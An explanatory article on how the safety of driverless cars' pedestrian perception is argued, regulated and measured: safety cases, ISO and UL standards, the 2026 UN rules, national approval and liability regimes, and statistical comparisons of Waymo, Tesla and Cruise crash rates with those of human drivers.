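| The car detects when it has left these conditions | Tests with dirty lenses and failed street lights | Engineers have thought of the main ways to leave them |

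If a test includes 3,000 pedestrians and the system detects none of them late, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence that the rate of late detections is at most 1 in 1,000. *The missing link* recommends generalising from test results only at the lowest level of the argument. Above that level, each claim should follow logically from the claims that support it, so that a reviewer who rejects the conclusion can find the step to dispute.

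The reviewer's main objection should be about the labels. If software labelled the recordings using the car's own sensors, it may have missed the same people the car missed. Suppose 30 more pedestrians in dark clothing crossed the road, and neither the labelling software nor the car detected them. The true miss rate would be 30 in 3,030, about ten times the claimed limit, but the developer would have recorded no misses. To answer the objection, the developer could ask people to search a sample of the raw recordings, or repeat some of the recordings with a thermal camera that the car does not carry.

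The reviewer should also ask who the 3,000 pedestrians were. If only 60 were children, the upper limit for children is 5 percent.

Even if the claim is true, the car may not be safe enough. Suppose it has to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 miles of night driving. If it misses 1 in 1,000, it fails to detect someone in its path once every 100,000 miles. Human driving results in about one reported injury of any kind per 1.3 million miles, based on the RAND figures. Some pedestrians would get out of the way, but the developer would still need a much lower miss rate, or a separate emergency system that catches most of the misses.

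### What a complete case involves

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. The diagram can make a missing link easier to spot, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is any good.

Few developers publish a complete safety case for learned perception. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. The case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that covers the scope of the case, the requirements, the data, the training, the testing and the installation of the network in the larger system. Under AMLAS, the data for the final tests must not have influenced the training in any way.

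The simulated system was meant for a deliberately tiny operational design domain, yet its case was large and needed 34 documents or other items of evidence. A robotaxi that drives all over a city would need far more. A reviewer is unlikely to read all of it with equal care, so the developer should identify the steps that safety depends on most.

Borg and colleagues also found that the formula for choosing between trained networks fixed important trade-offs. Such a formula can set how many false detections are acceptable in return for fewer missed pedestrians, so choosing the formula can be a safety decision even when it looks like a technical detail. They warn that their examples without pedestrians were of limited value because the training images were simulated. Real streets contain many more odd objects that a network might mistake for a person.

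### What the standards add

Four engineering standards shape most of these arguments. The table applies each one to a driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian at night.

| Standard | Possible cause of the failure | Evidence that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A broken cable or a memory error corrupts the camera image | Failure rates and tests of the backup camera |
| ISO 21448 | Every part works, but oncoming headlights hide the pedestrian | Tests in glare and a search for other conditions that cause misses |
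| ISO/PAS 8800 | The training data included too few people in dark clothing | Counts by clothing and lighting, with separate test results |
| UL 4600 | Nobody considered the situation or showed that it was rare enough | A complete safety case and an independent assessment of it |

ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters and how easily a driver could control it. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D. At level D, the target for random hardware failures is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or fewer than one per 3 billion miles at 30 mph. The developer of a driverless car cannot lower a rating by relying on a driver to control the hazard.

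ISO 21448, often called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise without any fault. It also covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, but not deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues describe a process in which engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the design where the risk is too high, and test the known dangerous scenarios. The engineers then search for unknown dangerous scenarios and estimate how likely the car is to encounter any that remain. That estimate is the weakest part of the process, because many different hazards are each rare but together add substantial risk.

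ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to machine learning, including how developers choose data, train and test a network, and monitor it in use. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less international agreement than a full standard needs.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case as a whole. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard contains long lists of things to consider, including maintenance and people who behave unpredictably near the car. These lists help developers avoid overlooking known hazards, but they cannot include hazards nobody has thought of.

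None of the four specifies a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. A developer can follow all of them carefully and still have a mediocre detector, so a certificate of compliance can't replace the test results.

### Writing the case to fit the decision

The company that writes a safety case usually also wants to launch the car. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) observes that engineers sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. They then tend to look for evidence that supports those decisions and have little reason to look for evidence against them.

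In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that caused the fire.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, raised the same concern about automated cars in comments to NHTSA. It supported safety cases but warned that without independent assessment they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough.

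One proposed remedy, described in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), is to accompany the safety argument with a confidence argument, which explains why the evidence should be trusted. Small doubts about individual steps add up. If the night-time claim needs all five steps in the table, and a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each, the confidence that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, assuming the doubts are independent. That leaves almost a one-in-four chance that at least one step is wrong.

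A second remedy is Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* applies it to automated cars. Developers must search for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and either answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt. The missing labels in the night-time example are a defeater. The method works only if the people searching want to find defeaters, so it is better to give the job to a team that gains nothing from the launch.

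Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to evaluate the claims itself or to require independent experts to do so. This is probably the most effective remedy, if the experts can examine raw recordings and run their own tests. The 30 unlabelled pedestrians appear nowhere in the documents, so even a careful reader would not find them. Assessors are also less independent when the developer chooses and pays them.

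A simpler protection is for the developer to state the pass mark before the test. Reviewers can then more easily judge an explanation for a worse score, such as the one Waymo gave for its pedestrian scenarios.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two sets of requirements for automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). The requirements are essentially the same, but they belong to different treaties. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the 1958 Agreement is for countries where regulators must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The 1998 Agreement also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

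Both versions use the competent and careful human driver as their benchmark, and both place five main duties on manufacturers.

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | What it can reveal about perception |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Manage risk from development to use on the road, with internal and independent audits | Whether engineers investigate and fix missed detections |
| Credible tests | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that each is accurate enough for its purpose | Whether the simulator reproduces darkness and glare |
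| Safety case | Connect claims about the car to arguments and evidence | Which groups of people and conditions the tests left out |
| In-service reporting | Report critical events promptly and wider trends periodically | Misses that lead to crashes or other recognised events |
| Data recording | Store safety-related data in a standard format that authorities can retrieve | What the system did before a crash |

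Sidley reports that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests to check a manufacturer's claims. However, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The explanation appears in a session report reproduced in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

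One advantage of this approach for learned perception is that an examiner who may question any part of the argument is harder to prepare for than a fixed test, which a developer can train a network to pass. However, the outcome also depends on the examiner's skill. Two authorities could read the same case for night-time driving, and only one might ask how the developer found its pedestrians. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria for comparing a car with a careful driver, so that manufacturers know what to prove and NHTSA can check it.

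Regulators are still filling gaps in the rules. In September the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority could have to enforce a rule without a stated way to check compliance. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a European Commission proposal for emergency recovery plans when a whole fleet fails, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut.

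GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce and trace to a cause after an accident. For example, the second step of the night-time safety case compares detected pedestrians with labels, so it needs a list of the objects the system detected. If an end-to-end system doesn't produce that list, the developer would need many more test encounters to distinguish good perception from luck.

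Software updates also complicate approval. A UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained network as a new version that must be validated and assessed again. The Netherlands has instead proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, which would avoid a new approval for each model update. That would be practical for developers that update their software every few weeks. But an audit would not show whether a new network misses more pedestrians than the old one, so developers should at least repeat the same perception tests on each version before release.

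The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, supports the UN rules. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes them as the beginning of an evolving framework, not final proof that the technology is safe.

### Their legal status

As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The forum approved the text in June, and the United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries and organisations in the 1958 Agreement in a notice dated 30 July. They have six months from that notice to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, which would take 13 of the 62 parties, the regulation will be adopted and take effect the same day, probably 30 January 2027.

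The notice confirms that Regulation 185 takes effect in January 2027. An official had told AFP to expect that date, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, while UN News wrote in June that the rules should take effect in about a month.

More than half of the parties to the 1958 Agreement took part in the vote, and all who voted supported the rules. Once the regulation is in force, countries that apply it will recognise each other's approvals. A party is not bound by the regulation if it objects or gives notice that it will not apply it from that date.

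GTR 26, by contrast, does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. The committee for the 1998 Agreement established it in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the agreement should start the process of adopting it, and must explain in writing if it decides that it cannot. The agreement also does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, though American developers may still follow it to sell cars elsewhere.

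A developer that claims in December 2026 to have "UN approval" for a driverless car therefore cannot mean approval under Regulation 185. The developer may mean Regulation 157 for conditional automation or Regulation 171 for supervised automation.

### Who decides and who is liable

National systems differ in who examines the evidence before release, and in who is responsible for a crash.

| Route | Who decides before release | Who is liable while the system drives | Position in December 2026 |
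|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority | Depends on national traffic law and product liability law | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government, which authorises the vehicle and holds a named company responsible | An insurer normally pays victims first and can recover the money from whoever was at fault | Detailed rules unfinished |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Government authorities, using a mandatory technical standard | Depends on traffic, product and local law | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028 |
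| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle, and some states also require a permit | Depends mainly on state law | No unified federal framework |

In the European Union, the manufacturer submits its evidence to an approval authority in one member state. According to the regulation's introduction on EUR-Lex, the authority has to assess, among other things, the manufacturer's safety management, the traffic scenarios it considered and the results of its simulations. Member states still regulate traffic and local transport services, so approval of the vehicle type does not determine where the cars may operate.

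The regulation does not assign liability for a crash either. In Germany, for example, the vehicle's keeper must normally compensate an injured person even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets a court presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove. This could help a pedestrian who cannot show why a neural network failed to detect them.

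**United Kingdom.** Under the 2024 Act, the company behind the system, called an authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives itself. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or careless driving, but must be ready to respond to a takeover request if the car's design relies on one. Cars that need nobody in charge must have a licensed operator.

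The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, which would cover an omission like Cruise's after its 2023 crash. The full system is not yet running. According to Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, the government still has to produce secondary legislation and procedures for approval, authorisation, licensing and monitoring, and British approval is expected to draw on the UN rules.

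China published the final text of its standard on 30 July 2026. A Chinese representative told the UN forum that the country's rules build on the draft of GTR 26 and add more detailed provisions. For example, according to GlobalAutoRegs, if a person fails to take over from a Level 3 system, the car must be able to change lanes and must try to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe.

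These requirements apply to the vehicle and do not determine who pays after a crash, though local rules can. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, the driver is responsible if there is one. If a fully driverless car is at fault, its owner or manager pays first and can then claim against the manufacturer for a defect.

**United States.** Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate or order a recall afterwards. States control whether and how automated cars operate on their roads. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, compared ten jurisdictions as of January 2026 and found three broad approaches:

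- Georgia and North Carolina require no special permit. A driverless car needs registration, insurance and compliance with existing law.
- Arizona and Washington also require the company to certify itself through a state process, plan how its cars will deal with the police, and report on their operation.
- California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require permission before a car operates, but the depth of review varies greatly.

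California has the most elaborate system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, and ties them to an operational design domain. A second agency must approve passenger services. Texas introduced its permit requirement in September 2025 but does not define an operational design domain for each company. The District of Columbia still requires a safety driver.

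Liability in the United States depends mainly on state law and the courts. A person supervising the automation often bears most of the responsibility, but not always all of it, as the Florida verdict against Tesla showed. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A driverless car has no supervising operator, so a claim is more likely to concern the company's design, maintenance or operation of the car.

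### The Cybercab audit and the gap in federal law

Tesla's Cybercab, which federal regulators audited in September 2026, shows how much self-certification leaves unexamined. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, but the federal standards were developed for vehicles with human drivers. Ahsan and colleagues note that the standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems.

An audit against those standards can establish whether a manufacturer was right to certify its car, for example on braking or passenger protection. It does not measure how often the perception system fails to detect people, so the night-time claim would remain unproven for the Cybercab even if it passed the audit.

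NHTSA is adapting its standards, but much of the work concerns vehicle design. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research into how 81 federal standards apply to unconventional vehicles, including automated ones. In January the agency also asked which standards no longer serve a useful safety purpose, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Removing a rule that assumes a car has pedals for a driver may make sense for a driverless car, but it provides no evidence about the software that replaces the driver.

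On 31 July NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, construction zones and remote assistance among the possible topics. The agency is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February. Sidley says it would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. The United States still had no such framework when Ahsan and colleagues submitted their paper in August. They cite a 2025 survey in which more than 93 percent of industry chief executives called such a framework the most important step towards safe deployment.

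A single federal system would spare companies from having to follow many sets of state rules. But if Congress overrode state permits without requiring an equally thorough federal review, California could lose its power to examine a car before release and get little in return. Consumer Reports therefore wants federal rules to set a minimum and leave states and cities free to collect data and oversee the cars on their streets.

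### What each route would catch

Suppose a driverless car performs well at night but fails to detect 1 in 20 people in wheelchairs. Its developer does not know about this failure because its recordings contain very few wheelchair users.

An EU authority could discover the fault by asking for results for each group or by running its own tests. The regulation's basic test, in which a pedestrian crosses in plain view at walking pace, would not reveal it. If examiners thought to use a dummy in a wheelchair, and the system missed it in 5 percent of runs, they would have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one miss in 20 runs (1 − 0.95²⁰) and a 95 percent chance in 60. Running the test 60 times is easy, so the main obstacle is thinking of it.

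The British system could reveal the fault in the same way. Its criminal penalties would also discourage the company from hiding known problems, but they would help less here because the company is unaware of the fault. China's detailed provisions should make results from different manufacturers easier to compare, but a fixed list of tests won't reveal the fault unless it includes wheelchair users, and developers may concentrate on the tests on the list.

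In Georgia, the car could start driving without any specialist review of its perception. California officials could ask about it before issuing a permit. If nobody asked, the fault would probably be discovered only through a crash, a reported near miss, or the developer's own checks. Federal investigators could then act, but someone might already have been hurt.

The American approach has one advantage for judging perception. Because several states allowed driverless cars early, Waymo has a long driverless record that authorities elsewhere can use when they examine its system. Stricter approval before release would have protected some people from early faults but delayed much of this evidence.

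Testing the complete car before release is unlikely, by any of these routes, to reveal a fault that kills someone once in a billion miles. An authority can still ask the developer what kinds of scene it searched, which misses it found and how it would recognise a new one on the road. The authority can also limit the first approval to the streets and conditions for which the answers are convincing. In the night-time example, it might allow the car on well-lit streets at 20 mph, where the car needs only about 11 metres to stop, until the developer has checked the missing labels and tested the system with enough children and wheelchair users to support a higher speed.

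## Comparing crash records with human drivers

Approval relies on predictions about how a car will drive. Once the car carries passengers, its crashes and mileage together provide direct evidence. In the United States, operators must report automated vehicles' crashes to NHTSA but need not report how far the vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Most of what is known about driverless cars' crash rates therefore concerns Waymo.

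### What a fair comparison needs

Waymo's crash reports can't be compared directly with police reports for human drivers, because Waymo had to report any physical contact, however slight. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, examined 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles from July 2021 to December 2024, when this rule applied. That is 7.4 crashes per million miles, almost twice the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported at most 64 of the 372 to the police, which is 1.28 per million miles, or 68 percent below the human rate.

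The crashes being compared also have to be similar in severity. About 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Injuries and airbag deployments are better measures than scrapes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that towing is a poor measure. In federal reports by all American operators, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle was towed in 159. Fleet operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

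Police records are incomplete even for injuries. NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to police, so researchers divide the police count by 0.68 to estimate the total.

The human drivers should also come from the same places and types of road as the automated cars. Waymo calculates that, in the areas where its cars drive, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be wrong for both.

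A fleet's crash rate should be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles, not crashes, because a fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because the average crash involved 1.8 vehicles. If the 1.9 figure were used, a fleet that crashed as often as the average human driver would look almost twice as bad.

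Finally, the count should include every crash, regardless of who was at fault. Fault can be disputed, and the operator has an interest in blaming someone else. A car that brakes abruptly for no reason may also cause crashes for which the law blames the driver behind.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in five metropolitan areas, where its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. It takes its own crash counts from its reports to NHTSA and the human rates from police and mileage records. It leaves out freeways and weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. The first three rows of the table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

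| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The percentage reduction is largest for single-vehicle crashes, with 2 injury crashes against an expected 72, and almost as large for collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 15 against an expected 404. It is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

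In most collisions with an automated car, the other vehicle hits it. Among the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars, Jang found that other vehicles struck the automated car about eight times for every time it struck one of them. For human drivers, the two kinds of crash are equally common. If the automated cars were causing these crashes by braking oddly, other drivers should hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit them 40 percent less often, but there were only 13 such crashes, so the difference could be chance.

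Waymo's researchers used the same approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles. They sorted crashes into 11 types, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and reported 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Peer reviewers can check such a method but do not normally recount the crashes. Others can recount them because Waymo publishes the report numbers and mileage.

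### A confidence interval from three crashes

The serious-injury figure is the most striking, but it is based on the fewest crashes. In the data through March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a 94.05 percent reduction. These figures imply about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones.

Three is a small number, and luck could have made it two or six. If cars like these would average m crashes over that distance, the chance of exactly k crashes is

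P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

A 95 percent confidence interval leaves out the values of m that make the actual count too surprising:

1. Raise m until a count of 3 or fewer has only a 2.5 percent chance. That happens at m = 8.77.
2. Lower m until a count of 3 or more has only a 2.5 percent chance. That happens at m = 0.62.
3. Divide both by the 50 expected crashes. The true rate is between 1.2 and 17.5 percent of the human rate, so the true cut is between roughly 82 and 99 percent.

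The interval reflects only chance variation in the count of 3, not any error in the figure of 50 for human drivers. If the correct human figure were 25, the reduction would be 88 percent, with an interval of 65 to 98 percent.

By June the expected number had risen to 58 and Waymo's count was still 3, which narrows the range for the reduction to 85 to 99 percent. Waymo's count may grow, because the company lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90 percent, with a range of about 77 to 96 percent.

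The published reduction in serious crashes has risen from 92 percent in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which covers 170 million miles, to 94 and then 95 percent. This is weak evidence that the cars are improving, because one more serious crash would have lowered the June figure to 93 percent.

### Why deaths remain unsettled

Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This exceeds the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. At the study's rate, human drivers would have been involved in fatal crashes about 6 times over Waymo's 271 million miles.

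Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately, because it considers the distance driven too short for a statistically significant result. Its serious-injury category includes them, so there were at most three fatal crashes, not counting any "unknown" cases. The table gives the 95 percent range for each possible count.

| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo car | True rate compared with human drivers |
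|---|---|
| 0 | At least 38% lower |
| 1 | Between 7% and more than 99% lower |
| 2 | Between 20% higher and 96% lower |
| 3 | Between 46% higher and 90% lower |

A difference of one or two crashes determines whether the record shows any improvement. The expected number is also rough, since the IIHS figures include faster roads than Waymo's cars mostly drive on. If the correct expected number were 4, even a single fatal crash would make the result inconclusive. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answered that we do not know, which is still correct for deaths.

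The reduction in serious injuries probably means fewer deaths too, because most kinds of crash that kill people also injure many more. Waymo adds that its cars do not speed or drive drunk or distracted, which removes leading causes of fatal crashes. Neither argument rules out a rare perception failure that is unusually deadly.

### Insurance claims and the IIHS study

Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. Researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against Waymo's driverless cars with claims against human drivers, adjusted by postal code. Their second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), property damage claims were 88 percent lower and injury claims 92 percent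 lower. The injury figure is based on two claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers, which gives a range of 72 to 99 percent for the reduction.

A liability claim depends on who might have to pay, so this method gives less weight to crashes that other people caused. It comes closer to measuring the harm the car is responsible for than to counting all crashes. Waymo supplied the mileage data and its employees helped write the study, so the study is only partly independent.

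The IIHS study is arguably more independent, because the insurer-funded institute paid for it. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records, which left 977 separate incidents. They then excluded about a quarter, including those on private property and those in which a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, at least two of the three researchers had to agree on whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Otherwise, all three discussed it. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which works against Waymo.

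Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent below the human rate, with a 95 percent range of 60 to 75 percent. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The overall rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

The study still relies on the mileage that Waymo reports and on crash descriptions that operators write, often with parts blacked out. Jang's study shows why the wording matters. It used a language model to classify the descriptions of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party. The model classified the car as the striking party in only 7, even though its instructions were to consider only the contact. Human readers may do better, but video and impact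 data would make the result more reliable.

### Did the company choose an easy benchmark?

Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo. The IIHS figures allow a check on Waymo's human benchmark. The table shows injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. The IIHS rate is divided by 0.68 to account for unreported crashes, the same adjustment Waymo makes.

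| City | IIHS | IIHS, corrected | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

Waymo's human benchmark and the IIHS figure agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times higher. Some of this gap is justified, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving and where human drivers crash more. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers, so an examiner should check its benchmark most closely.

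Replacing it shows how much depends on it:

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes expected | Cut, with 183 actual crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 1,024 | 82% |
| Waymo's, without the correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 74% |
| IIHS's corrected rate in San Francisco, Waymo's elsewhere | 625 | 71% |
| Both changes | 425 | 57% |

The last row is almost certainly too harsh on Waymo. It treats downtown San Francisco as the whole region, and it compares injuries reported to the police with a Waymo count that includes any alleged injury. Even so, Waymo's cars have fewer than half the injury crashes of human drivers. The choice of benchmark affects the size of the improvement but does not account for all of it.

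### Empty cars, newer cars and sober drivers

A driverless car often has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang found an injury in 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66 percent of comparable crashes with human drivers. The driverless figure was 44 percent when the automated car had people in it, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human crashes.

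Airbag deployments provide a check on the injury figure, because Waymo says the airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82 percent (about 77 to 85 percent, allowing only for chance), as much as injury crashes did. Police records are also more complete for these crashes, and Waymo applies no correction for unreported ones. The airbag figure is probably the best in the data for judging how well the car drives.

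Someone comparing a robotaxi trip with the same trip in a private car should also count the empty miles driven to reach the passenger. If 4 miles in 10 were empty, a crash rate that was 18 percent of the human rate per mile driven would be 30 percent of it per mile with a passenger, so the reduction would be 70 percent instead of 82 percent.

Newer vehicles explain little of the difference. The Swiss Re study also compared the automated cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which had modern crash-avoidance features. Against this benchmark, the reductions were 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injury, each only two percentage points smaller than in the main comparison.

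Waymo's benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, who can't be excluded because nobody records how many miles they drive. If alert, sober drivers have half as many serious-injury crashes per mile as the average driver, they would have had 29 over the distance Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's 3 crashes would still be 90 percent fewer, with a range of 70 to 98 percent. So the cars probably do better than careful drivers too, though the true crash rate of careful drivers is unknown and half the average is an assumption.

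### Freeways, new software and new cities

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways. The company began freeway service in 2025 and paused it in May 2026 because of construction zones, and California banned it in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, three Waymo taxis had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another reportedly failed to obey a police vehicle slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A crash count would therefore have given no warning, so regulators also need reports of dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash.

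The totals also combine years of different software. Waymo replies that researchers normally pool versions when they study a safety technology, and that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals gives a rough test of the recent software. Over the 50.7 million miles in between, Waymo had about 27 injury crashes against an expected 161, or 83 percent fewer. If Waymo did not revise its older figures, the latest software therefore seems to do about as well as earlier versions, though these records cannot reveal a fault introduced by a later update.

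The limited coverage of new cities is a more serious gap. The comparison covers five metropolitan areas, none with much snow, and Waymo now operates in about 15. Early results from a new city are also weak evidence. In Austin, two crashes put Waymo slightly above the human rate in the IIHS study, but after 21 million miles its injury crashes there are 84 percent below Waymo's benchmark. In Atlanta, the cars have had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and would have had none about one time in seven.

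Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo does not yet operate. Similar results in several quite different cities make a good result in the next city more likely, but they are much weaker evidence about a city with icy roads.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's claim that its European drivers have 4.1 times fewer accidents when supervising its system raises a problem beyond the mix of roads. It measures a person and a system together. Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes over a certain distance, and compare two systems:

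- System A would crash 1,000 times by itself. Attentive drivers prevent 980 of these crashes, leaving 20.
- System B would crash 20 times by itself. Its drivers prevent none of them, leaving 20.

Both companies can truthfully say that supervised driving with their system is five times safer than unassisted human driving. If the driver leaves the car, system B stays five times safer than a human driver, while system A becomes ten times more dangerous.

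A supervised crash rate therefore cannot show whether a car is ready to drive alone, however many miles it covers. To show that, Tesla would have to publish how often drivers took over and what the car would otherwise have done, as Waymo did when it simulated what would have happened if its safety drivers had not intervened. The European figure is sound evidence even about supervised driving only if "accident" is defined the same way with the system on and off.

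### Other robotaxis

Tesla's unsupervised cars had driven nearly two million miles by the end of September. At Waymo's benchmark rates for Austin, human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes over that distance, and an average of 0.34 serious-injury crashes. An ordinary driver would have a 71 percent chance of driving that far without a serious-injury crash, so a record with none would be almost no evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers. Miles driven by Tesla's Bay Area robotaxis don't count toward the total because those cars carry safety monitors. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

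Waymo's results should not be assumed to apply to other companies, as Cruise's record shows. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles by the time it stopped, so it had roughly 8 such crashes per million miles, about six times Waymo's rate and more than three times the human rate in the San Francisco area. The mileage is approximate, and the true gap with human drivers was probably smaller because Cruise drove mostly in the dense city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which used early data from San Francisco, also found that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's.

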